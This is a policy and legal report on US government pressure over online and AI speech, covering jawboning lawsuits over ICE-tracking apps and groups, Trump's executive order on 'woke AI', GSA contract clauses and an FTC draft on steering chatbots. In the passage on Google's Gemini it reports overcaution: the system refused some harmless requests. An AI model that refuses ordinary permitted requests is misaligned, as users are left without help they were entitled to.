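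Judges commonly weigh four factors, none of them decisive: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned bad consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. The federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) that a threat can be unlawful even if the company ignores it. In that case, a sheriff had pressed credit-card companies to stop serving a website that carried adult advertisements.

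### The Biden administration and the platforms

Some of the federal contacts with platforms that people now blame on Joe Biden's administration happened while Donald Trump was president. Before the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent platforms reports from state and local officials about false posts on how to vote, and the FBI warned platforms about foreign accounts.

After Biden took office in January 2021, government pressure on platforms mainly concerned Covid-19 vaccines. White House staff emailed Facebook for months, asking why certain posts were still up and what the company was doing to limit them. In July 2021 the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, published an advisory on health misinformation. The next day Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and a few days later a White House spokeswoman said the administration was reviewing Section 230, the law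 that shields platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts. In August Facebook announced that it had removed dozens of accounts, pages and groups linked to twelve people whom the Center for Countering Digital Hate had blamed for much of the anti-vaccine material online.

Internal emails later obtained by the House Judiciary Committee show that the pressure influenced Facebook. Nick Clegg, who ran its global affairs, wanted to be more responsive to the White House because the company had more important issues to resolve with it, such as the rules on transferring data from Europe. Another executive told Clegg that Facebook had removed claims that the virus was man-made partly because of pressure from the administration, and that the company should not have removed them.

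In an August 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months to censor Covid-19 posts, including jokes, but that the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had screamed and cursed at his employees. The emails are better evidence than either statement because Facebook's executives wrote them to each other at the time, whereas by 2024 Zuckerberg had reasons to please Republicans.

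Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred much of the government from pressing platforms about lawful posts, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court overturned the ban by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a personal injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them. The plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials, nor show that they were likely to be harmed in the same way again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines,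 had standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook.

The majority did not decide whether the Biden administration had done anything wrong, though the ruling is sometimes cited as finding that it had not. No court decided the question afterwards either, because the case went back to Louisiana and ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. In it, the surgeon general's office, CISA and the Centers for Disease Control agreed not to threaten platforms with punishment to make them suppress lawful speech. By then the agencies answered to Trump, who had condemned the Biden administration's contacts with platforms, so neither side had much reason to defend those contacts.

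### The Chicago Facebook group and Eyes Up

Kassandra Rosado started the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025. Members posted where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. The group stayed small until ICE began a large operation in Chicago that September. By October it had nearly 100,000 members, according to Rosado and Hodges's *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), or about 70,000, according to the Miami Herald.

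Mark Hodges, who runs a video production company in Indiana, built an app called Eyes Up to store videos of ICE operations as evidence of possible abuses. Hodges or a moderator reviews each video before it goes public, so the officers have usually left long before anyone can see where they were. Apple approved the app in August 2025.

Federal officials had been threatening people over similar material since the summer. Their main target was ICEBlock, an app that showed users where others had reported ICE officers. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said on television that its developer had "better watch out". Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said she was working with the Justice Department to see whether they could prosecute CNN for reporting on the app.

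On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas. Apple removed ICEBlock on 2 October and Eyes Up the next day. Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and said Apple had done so. On 12 October the activist Laura Loomer used social media to draw Bondi's and Noem's attention to Rosado's group, and Facebook disabled it the following day. Bondi said Facebook had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department and alleged that people were using the group to "dox and target" officers. Doxing means publishing someone's personal details so that others can find them. Noem also credited the department and promised to prosecute anyone who doxed ICE agents.

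Facebook told Rosado that the group had broken its rules "multiple times". Its moderators had removed only five of the group's thousands of posts, and had told her that such violations by members "don't hurt your group". When reporters asked whether the government had requested the removal, a Facebook spokesperson declined to comment and pointed them to Bondi's post. The removal came nine months after Zuckerberg loosened Meta's content rules in the name of free expression.

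Rosado and Hodges sued in February 2026 with help from the free-speech group FIRE. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that in April Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the officials' "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment. He issued a formal injunction on 5 May.

No appeals court ruled on the case. The government asked Alonso to dismiss it in June, according to Gibson and Hefter's case summary, *Rosado v. Bondi* (2026). On 12 November the government instead agreed to make the injunction permanent, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in FIRE's *VICTORY*. An agreed order from a trial court binds only the parties, although the Indianapolis Focal writes that this one set a precedent. Other judges may find Alonso's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

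### The four factors in both cases

| Factor | Biden officials and Covid-19 posts | Bondi, Noem and ICE apps and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Many requests and complaints, some of them angry | Bondi called it "demanding" |
| Power over the company | Indirect for the White House, which could press for new laws | Direct, since both could start criminal investigations |
| Mention of consequences | Talk of reviewing Section 230 | Repeated talk of prosecution, aimed at developers, CNN and users |
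| How the company took it | Facebook worried about its other business with the White House, but refused some requests | Apple and Facebook acted quickly; Apple says it made its own decision |

The case against Bondi and Noem is stronger than the Biden case on the first three factors. Congress would have to act before a company lost its Section 230 protection, while a prosecutor can open an investigation right away. The Biden case has better evidence on the fourth factor because Facebook's emails are public. The messages between the Justice Department and Apple are private, and Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) points out that they could show whether the demand came with a threat.

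The main difference between the two cases is that Bondi and Noem publicly claimed credit. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had thousands of pages of emails but could not tie a given removal to a given official. Rosado had a post in which the attorney general announced that her department had got the group removed. The standing rule therefore makes it easier to sue officials who publicize their pressure than those who apply it privately, though private pressure is probably more dangerous.

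Boasts can also be inaccurate. Bondi later said that "Apple and Google" had taken down "the ICEBlock apps", but Tsai (2025) notes in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that ICEBlock had no Android version for Google to remove. Bondi may have meant similar apps.

Apple denies that it gave in. In July 2026 it wrote to Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, that it had reviewed these apps again because of information from law enforcement after the Dallas shooting, and that live locations gave attackers a "potential roadmap for targeted violence". The FBI had found that the gunman researched how to track ICE agents, but it did not say that he had used an app. Tsai recalls that Apple has banned similar apps before, including some for avoiding drink-driving checkpoints and, in 2019, one that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police.

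This is a reasonable defence of removing ICEBlock, but a poor one of removing Eyes Up, which gave no live locations. Apple removed Eyes Up under a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited" content. According to the complaint, which cites Apple's own reports, the company removed only seven apps by American developers under that rule from 2022 to 2024. Google still offers Eyes Up. But no public statement by Bondi or Noem names Eyes Up, so Apple may have removed more than the officials asked for. Companies under pressure have an obvious reason to do this, since keeping a borderline app barely benefits Apple and could lead the attorney general to contact it again.

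### The company's own right to choose

Courts could not solve the problem by making platforms carry everything, because platforms have First Amendment rights too. In response to complaints of bias against conservatives, Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for further analysis, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not interfere with that expression to achieve the balance of opinion it prefers.

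*Moody* gives a company a strong answer to an official who wants different content rules, and it also protects the company against its users. If Facebook freely chooses to remove a group, the group's founder generally has no constitutional claim against anyone. Rosado therefore had to show that Facebook's choice was not really free. Only Facebook knew for certain whether it was, and it did not want to discuss it.

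### What a court can repair

Judge Alonso's order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), bars officials from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook or Apple into suppressing, or continuing to suppress, Rosado's group or Hodges's app. It also required the government to notify both companies, including each person its officials had contacted earlier. It does not require Facebook or Apple to restore anything. Neither company was a defendant, and *Moody* would give both a good argument against being forced to do so.

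Neither seems to have restored anything so far. Rosado opened a second group, with stricter rules, on the day the first one disappeared. By February it had about 50,000 members, roughly half the original number by her count, and the Miami Herald reported in May that it was still running. In mid-November The Indianapolis Focal reported that Eyes Up was available from Google Play and the app's own website, and that Apple had rejected Hodges's appeal. Even a full restoration would come too late for some purposes, since people in Chicago no longer need to know where ICE officers were in October 2025.

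Damages are also hard to win, so an official who pressures a company risks little more than an order to stop. The Supreme Court has refused to let people claim damages from federal officials for retaliating against their speech. People can sue state officials, but those officials often have qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. After the NRA's unanimous victory, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo had this immunity.

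The law protects users least when a company changes its content rules before any official asks. If Meta's executives relaxed or tightened the rules because they expected a new administration to dislike a certain kind of post, no official would have called, written or named a target, so a user harmed by the change would have no official act to challenge. Earlier threats may be part of the reason for such a change, as Trump's 2024 threats against Zuckerberg may have been for Meta, but a judge would want to see them linked to a specific removal.

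### The case for letting officials speak

Strict limits on jawboning, or informal government pressure, have drawbacks. Voters elect officials partly to argue about public problems, and a president who thinks a company is spreading dangerous falsehoods about a vaccine should be able to say so, even rudely. Agencies also often know things that platforms do not, such as which accounts a foreign intelligence service is running. The State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook the day after the Louisiana judge issued his ban in 2023, even though the ban had exceptions for crime and national security. Careful government lawyers will tend to forbid any contact that might later look like pressure, even when it is useful.

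Bondi and Noem could similarly argue that they were simply reporting a crime. Doxing officers can get them killed, and a Homeland Security spokeswoman maintained that apps of this kind were illegal. But a prosecutor who believes a post is criminal can charge its author, and then has to prove it. Bondi's department got the group removed without proving anything, and nearly all its posts were by people nobody had accused of a crime.

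The same distinction between persuasion and threats helps defend some of what Biden's officials did. Forwarding a false post about the date of an election, with no hint of consequences, is persuasion at most. Months of White House complaints followed by public talk of changing the liability law are harder to defend, even if the officials were right about the vaccines, because the test does not depend on whether the speech was true.

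The Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act in the Senate in June 2026. The bill would let people sue federal officials who coerce or try to coerce a platform, a broadcaster or an AI provider, but officials would remain free to persuade these companies. It responds to complaints about both the Biden and Trump administrations, including the Trump administration's pressure over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). The government would also have to disclose its communications with such companies about users' speech (McKinney, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*, 2026). This requirement may be more valuable than the right to sue, since it would supply the link between contact and removal that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. Mike Masnick called the bill's text "not bad" in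 Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), although he regards many of the claims against Biden's officials as false.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in September, but the full Senate has not yet passed it. A rival bill, the COLLUDE Act, targets the companies instead of the government. In *The COLLUDE Act Punishes the Victims of Jawboning*, Inserra (2026) objects that the act would leave companies worse off, caught between an official's threat and a penalty for complying, and would do nothing to restrain the official.

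### When a model writes the text

All these cases involve a human speaker whose words a company carried. An assistant's answer has no such speaker, and US courts have not settled whether it counts as protected speech. Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform still expresses a human choice if it hands moderation to an AI system that decides by itself what is hateful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. At that early stage, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The case settled before a higher court could rule.

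A developer that writes rules for political answers, trains its model to follow them and corrects it when its answers break them is doing something quite close to what *Moody* protects. Its claim to that protection is weaker for an answer that nobody at the company planned or wanted. A court could also leave aside whose speech the answer is and ask only whether the government was trying to control what people read, which was the real objection in *Bantam Books*.

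Attorney General Bailey's letters about the ranking of presidents would look bad under the four factors, because he warned the companies about a law he could enforce. If the rankings are protected speech, OpenAI or Google could have sued him. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, sued the attorney general of Texas over a demand for its records, and a federal appeals court upheld an order in its favour in 2025. But a company that sells products in Missouri and wants many other things from governments has less reason to fight than a small campaigning organisation.

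If the developer chooses not to sue, it is hard to see who else could. Rosado noticed at once that her group was gone, but a person who asks a chatbot about Trump has no way of knowing that last month's answer was more critical. Even a user who found out might lack standing, because the *Murthy* majority rejected the idea that anyone who wants to hear a speaker can sue over that speaker's censorship. The majority required a specific connection between the listener and the speaker, and a court would first have to decide who the speaker of a chatbot's answer is.

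## Federal contract terms on what a model may say

The legal limits on threats are harder to apply to a contract, because a company can turn it down. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market but had a duty not to buy ones that put an ideological agenda ahead of accuracy.

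### From the order to the agencies

The first principle is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and say when reliable evidence is limited or conflicting.

The second is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

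The order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "ideological". Its opening section comes closest, with a list of what DEI means in AI. Few people would defend some of the items, such as distorting facts about race or sex. Another item is the "incorporation" of certain concepts, including critical race theory, systemic racism and unconscious bias (the idea that people treat others differently because of attitudes they don't know they have). A model that explained any of these to a student would be incorporating it in some sense, so how far the principle reaches depends heavily on who interprets it.

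In December 2025, Vought issued memorandum M-26-04, which instructs agencies on how to carry out the order. It repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask every seller of a model for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so they can comply with little extra work, and agencies learn little about a model's politics.

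An agency may ask the seller for more if the planned use calls for it, as a public chatbot might. It can request system prompts, filters, and the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as tests with prompt pairs. A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in political direction, for example one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them.

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05* (2026), an acquisition letter on the principles, took effect on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The order has no end date, but the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

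Vought also told agencies to label the relevant terms as "material" to eligibility and payment. The label makes it easier for agencies to end a contract when a seller refuses to correct a problem. It also makes overstating a model's neutrality riskier, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement about a material term to get federal money can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

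### Judgments that the user asks for or can see

The first half of the exception in the second principle covers judgments the user prompts. If a federal employee asks for the strongest case for or against slavery reparations, the model may write a one-sided answer.

The second half covers judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user. Trump directed the budget office to let sellers meet this requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A developer could therefore deliberately give its model a political outlook, as long as it did so openly. On this reading, the neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule, and a published rulebook such as OpenAI's Model Spec would probably satisfy much of it.

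The exception, however, covers only the ban on what developers build in. The separate requirement that a model be a neutral tool still applies, so an agency could reject a model with an openly declared slant. The exception also doesn't excuse a false answer to a factual question. The end user must have access, so showing the system prompt to a contracting officer is not enough when the user is a citizen typing a question into the agency's chatbot.

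The ban applies to judgments built into a model "intentionally." It does not clearly cover a model that leans left because of the text it learned from, since nobody chose that slant. An agency objecting to such a model would have to rely on the vaguer requirement of neutrality.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy commercial products, so its standard terms apply to many suppliers. It wrote a clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001, and changed the clause's political terms considerably over about seven months.

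The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed the two principles, and GSA again named DEI as an example of dogma. The draft left out the order's exception, so a contractor could not intentionally encode a partisan judgment even if the user could see it. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring method) and did not have to show them to the contractor.

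GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it was stricter than the first only in its terms on unbiased AI. GSA deleted "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. A company could have been in breach if its model produced a partisan answer, even if it had tried hard to prevent one. GSA also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts.

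The June draft was more lenient in other respects. It no longer mentioned DEI. The government could still test without warning, but would have to disclose its benchmarks if it cited bias to act against a contractor. Contractors would also get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

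At the end of September GSA issued a third version, which dropped the central demand, the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. This keeps the substance of the truth-seeking principle but omits the neutrality principle.

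| Term | March draft | June draft | Issued text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | "Ensure" both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Ban on ideological judgments | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, without naming DEI | Removed |
| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but with disclosure if the government acts on the result | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
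| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays, up to a cap set for each contract | Contractor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

The issued text broadens the government's right to suspend a model, which no longer depends on a performance problem. It is unclear from Will's account whether the government must still reveal a benchmark it uses against a contractor. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output.

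The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, assistants and document tools in which a language model is a material feature, and it overrides a supplier's own terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its usual regulations before completing formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

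GSA could soften its own clause, but it could not change the order. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when the principles nearly disappeared from the clause. But the clause still requires contractors to supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and Vought's memorandum still requires agencies to include terms about the principles in every new contract for a model. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore need to add such terms itself.

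### A question about unconscious bias

Suppose a company sells an assistant to a federal personnel office under a $2 million order, and a manager asks it whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A careful answer would mention experiments in which researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names, and employers often favoured some groups over others. It would add that psychologists disagree about how much of this is unconscious and how well tests of unconscious attitudes predict behaviour. An agency that objected because the answer discusses a concept on Trump's list would have to argue that an accurate answer was ideological. The manager asked about the concept, and the truth-seeking principle requires the assistant to answer truthfully and acknowledge the dispute.

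The case is harder to judge if the manager asks for a checklist for job interviews and the assistant adds an unrequested warning about unconscious bias. If the company's system prompt called for such warnings, the company acted intentionally, and its best defence is that users can read the prompt. If the assistant learned to add them from personnel manuals in its training text, nobody encoded anything intentionally. The warning might be identical in both cases, so the agency could not tell from the answer alone which had happened.

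Before the sale, the company would have supplied the four basic items. The agency could also have asked for the system prompt, the filters and the results of the company's prompt-pair tests, which might have shown where the warning came from.

To test the assistant itself, the agency could ask for the evidence that unconscious bias affects hiring, then for the evidence that it does not, and compare the length, the hedging and any refusals. It could also send the checklist request 100 times and count how many checklists contain a warning. Trump's order gives no threshold for failure, and GSA lets the government choose the test. If 70 of the checklists contained a warning, agencies might disagree about whether the warnings were unsolicited ideology or ordinary personnel advice.

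If the agency decides that the assistant has failed, it can suspend the assistant immediately under GSA's clause. The order gives the company a reasonable period to correct the fault before termination. The simplest correction is probably to add a line to this customer's system prompt telling the assistant to discuss unconscious bias only when asked. If the company refuses, the agency can try to terminate the contract and charge the company for removing the system, up to GSA's cap of $500,000. The company could reply that it made reasonable efforts and that the warning contained no factual error. Termination would be easier to defend if the agency had written the neutrality principle into the order itself. The agency can suspend the assistant without having this argument, so suspension is more useful against a supplier that disagrees.

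### The case for the rule

The government, like any buyer, may specify what it wants from the AI assistants it buys. Officials will use them to summarise evidence and draft letters to the public, and if an official copies a slanted answer into a letter, that answer becomes the government's statement. Taxpayers of every political persuasion pay for the software. It would also be strange for the United States to buy an assistant that campaigns when it already forbids most federal employees to do so on duty.

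Supporters can also point to a real case in which a developer's social aims caused factual errors. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew popes, America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various races. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "a doctor", but had not allowed for requests about specific historical people or groups. The system had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Trump's order cites the images of the pope and the founders, without naming Gemini, as proof that DEI can make AI inaccurate.

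The episode is good evidence that a developer's own choices can introduce this kind of error and that its internal checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence that the country needed a purchasing rule, because public ridicule made Google act within days without one. Vought's memorandum also applies automatically only to language models. For separate image tools, agencies must use it as a guide where practicable.

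Researchers, including some at Brookings, have repeatedly measured left-leaning answers in mainstream assistants, which gives conservatives a reason to doubt that developers will correct the problem on their own. But the ban on building judgments into models may not cover slant that comes from training text.

### The case against it

The most serious objection is that deciding what counts as ideology is itself political. Trump's order names only concepts that the American left uses more than the right does, though a model could push right-wing ideas on users just as easily. Vought and GSA improved on this by no longer naming DEI, but their vaguer wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever runs the tests.

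Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that it makes sense to evaluate models for bias but that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label material they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the issued clause gives officials less opportunity for this than the drafts did, but warns that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the duty of accuracy broadly. Either party could do this. A Democratic administration, for example, could use the same words against a model that volunteered doubts about climate policy or gender medicine.

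Secret tests make vague contract terms riskier, because a company cannot work toward a standard it has never seen. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* raised this objection to the March draft. It also objected that some state laws increasingly expect companies to test AI systems for unfair treatment of different groups, and that a federal agency could call that testing ideological. A company might then have to choose between satisfying a state regulator and keeping a federal customer.

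Some secrecy is defensible, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them and change nothing else. But the government could keep the questions hidden and still publish its scoring method and a few examples, as examination boards do. The June draft's compromise was disclosure when the government acts on a result, which would at least have let a contractor contest it.

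The remaining objection is that terms written for agencies could also affect the product that the public uses, although Trump disclaimed any wish to regulate the private market. How likely this is depends on where the company makes the change. A separate system prompt for government customers takes little work and affects nobody else, and Vought's memorandum mentions customisable instructions of this kind. But GSA's clause calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, and customers usually share the same trained model.

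### How suppliers responded

Many of the more than 75 comments on the June draft were about who is responsible for a model rather than about free speech. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform answerable for a third party's AI and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that agencies would lose access to open-weight models, because the publishers of those models may have no contract with the government and never see its data, and so could not meet the terms.

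The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, addressed politics more directly. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected on behalf of companies that use or resell models. Will quotes the coalition as saying that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is hard to dispute, since a reseller can add a system prompt but cannot inspect or alter the training. GSA seems to have accepted much of the criticism, because in the issued text it asks for reasonable efforts and adds exemptions for fully open models. The rule's effect on the companies' models has been less visible than these changes to the rule.

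There is little evidence that any supplier altered a model to satisfy the rule. Brookings found no general move to the right, but that finding predates GSA's clause. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after Trump's order. The order may have prompted them, but both companies had worked on the subject before and had other customers to reassure.

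Outsiders may not learn of such changes in the future either, because any notice of increased bias under the GSA clause goes to the government. The clause has also been in force for less than two months, and a developer may need longer to train and release a new model.

### The government's break with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The Defense Department also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors.

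Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it reviewed the case. Neither court made a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

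The dispute shows that a supplier that refuses one department's terms can lose the business of every federal agency, and some private business as well. The 25% cap in GSA's clause doesn't limit such losses. The dispute doesn't show that the government would punish a company over an answer about unconscious bias, because it was about military uses, and no official accused Claude of giving the wrong political answers in the demand that started it.

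The March draft of the clause, published about a week after the break, would have extended a similar demand to civilian agencies. GSA wanted a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a rule against systems refusing requests because of their maker's own policies. That rule would have covered refusals on political subjects as well as military ones. GSA removed both terms in June, as Pullin and colleagues note. A supplier aware of what happened to Anthropic may still decide, even before any agency has run a test, that a dispute over a few political answers is not worth the risk.

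## Consumer-protection law applied to a chatbot's political answers

Consumer-protection law covers any company that sells to the public, whereas contract terms bind only those that sell to the government. Officials in Missouri and Washington have argued that this law also covers an assistant's political answers. They say that if a company advertises an assistant as accurate but secretly sets it to favour one political side, its customers get a different product from the one they chose. By this reasoning, a company that disclosed the slant would not be deceiving its customers.

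The main federal agency in this field is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Since 1983 it has applied a test for deception with three parts:

1. The company makes a representation, omits something or engages in a practice.
2. This is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to find anyone who fell for it.
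3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC presumes that an outright advertising claim is material, because companies rarely advertise things their customers don't care about. For implied claims and omissions, it often needs evidence of what customers expected, such as a survey. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Most states have similar consumer-protection laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

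### The Missouri letters

Andrew Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer-protection law, the Merchandising Practices Act, in his July 2025 letters about the chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism. He sent one to Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

Bailey considered the rankings factually wrong because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, brokered agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members. He reasoned that a chatbot that ignored these facts might be rigged, and that a company marketing a rigged chatbot as a neutral source of facts would be deceiving people in Missouri. He demanded internal records that would show whether staff had suppressed or downgraded material to produce a curated answer.

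The theory fits the three-part test badly. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a judgement, and Trump's place in it depends on how much weight is given to his moving the US embassy to Jerusalem and how much to his 2022 dinner with the Holocaust denier Nick Fuentes. The user had asked for a ranking and got one. The answers were also poor evidence of a secret instruction, since models trained on much the same text could agree without one. FIRE objected that Bailey was threatening companies over protected opinion. Missouri had recently argued in *Murthy* that officials must not press platforms to change what people can read.

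No lawsuit followed, and there is no public sign that any of the four companies changed an answer because of Bailey's letters. He left office that September for a senior post at the FBI.

### The FTC's proposal

Trump gave federal backing to applying consumer-protection law to chatbots' answers in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order's main aim was to stop states from regulating AI in different ways. One section directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

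The FTC (2026) published a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month. The FTC argues that AI companies tell the public, outright or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer they can produce. It cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect truthful answers and have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort them (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). In the FTC's view, a company that steers its system towards such an objective without adequate notice is likely to deceive consumers.

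The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The FTC distinguishes this from hallucination, where a model gives a false answer because of technical limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucination alone is not deceptive under the draft, but a company that misstates how often its model hallucinates may be breaking the law.

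Much ordinary training falls between deliberate distortion and error. Developers teach assistants to refuse some requests and treat others carefully, and PPC Land notes that the FTC does not say where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. The FTC lists public pressure to avoid politically inflammatory answers as one possible motive for steering. A developer could therefore be at legal risk for quietly training its assistant never to say which party has the better tax plan, even though many people would call that restraint neutral.

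A chatbot can pick up a political slant from its training text without the company steering it. The ordinary deception test does not depend on intent, so if the company advertised "no political bias" after its own tests had found a consistent lean, the advertisement could still be deceptive.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but the FTC does not accept a sentence in the terms of service or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues. It explains how the FTC reads existing law, and a court need not agree.

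The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August. No final version or enforcement case based on it seems to have appeared since, though the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential until it acts.

### Colorado's law

The FTC devotes part of the draft to Colorado, whose original AI law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", including results that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. The FTC argues that a developer afraid of liability might quietly alter accurate outputs to even out the results. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported this as a warning to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

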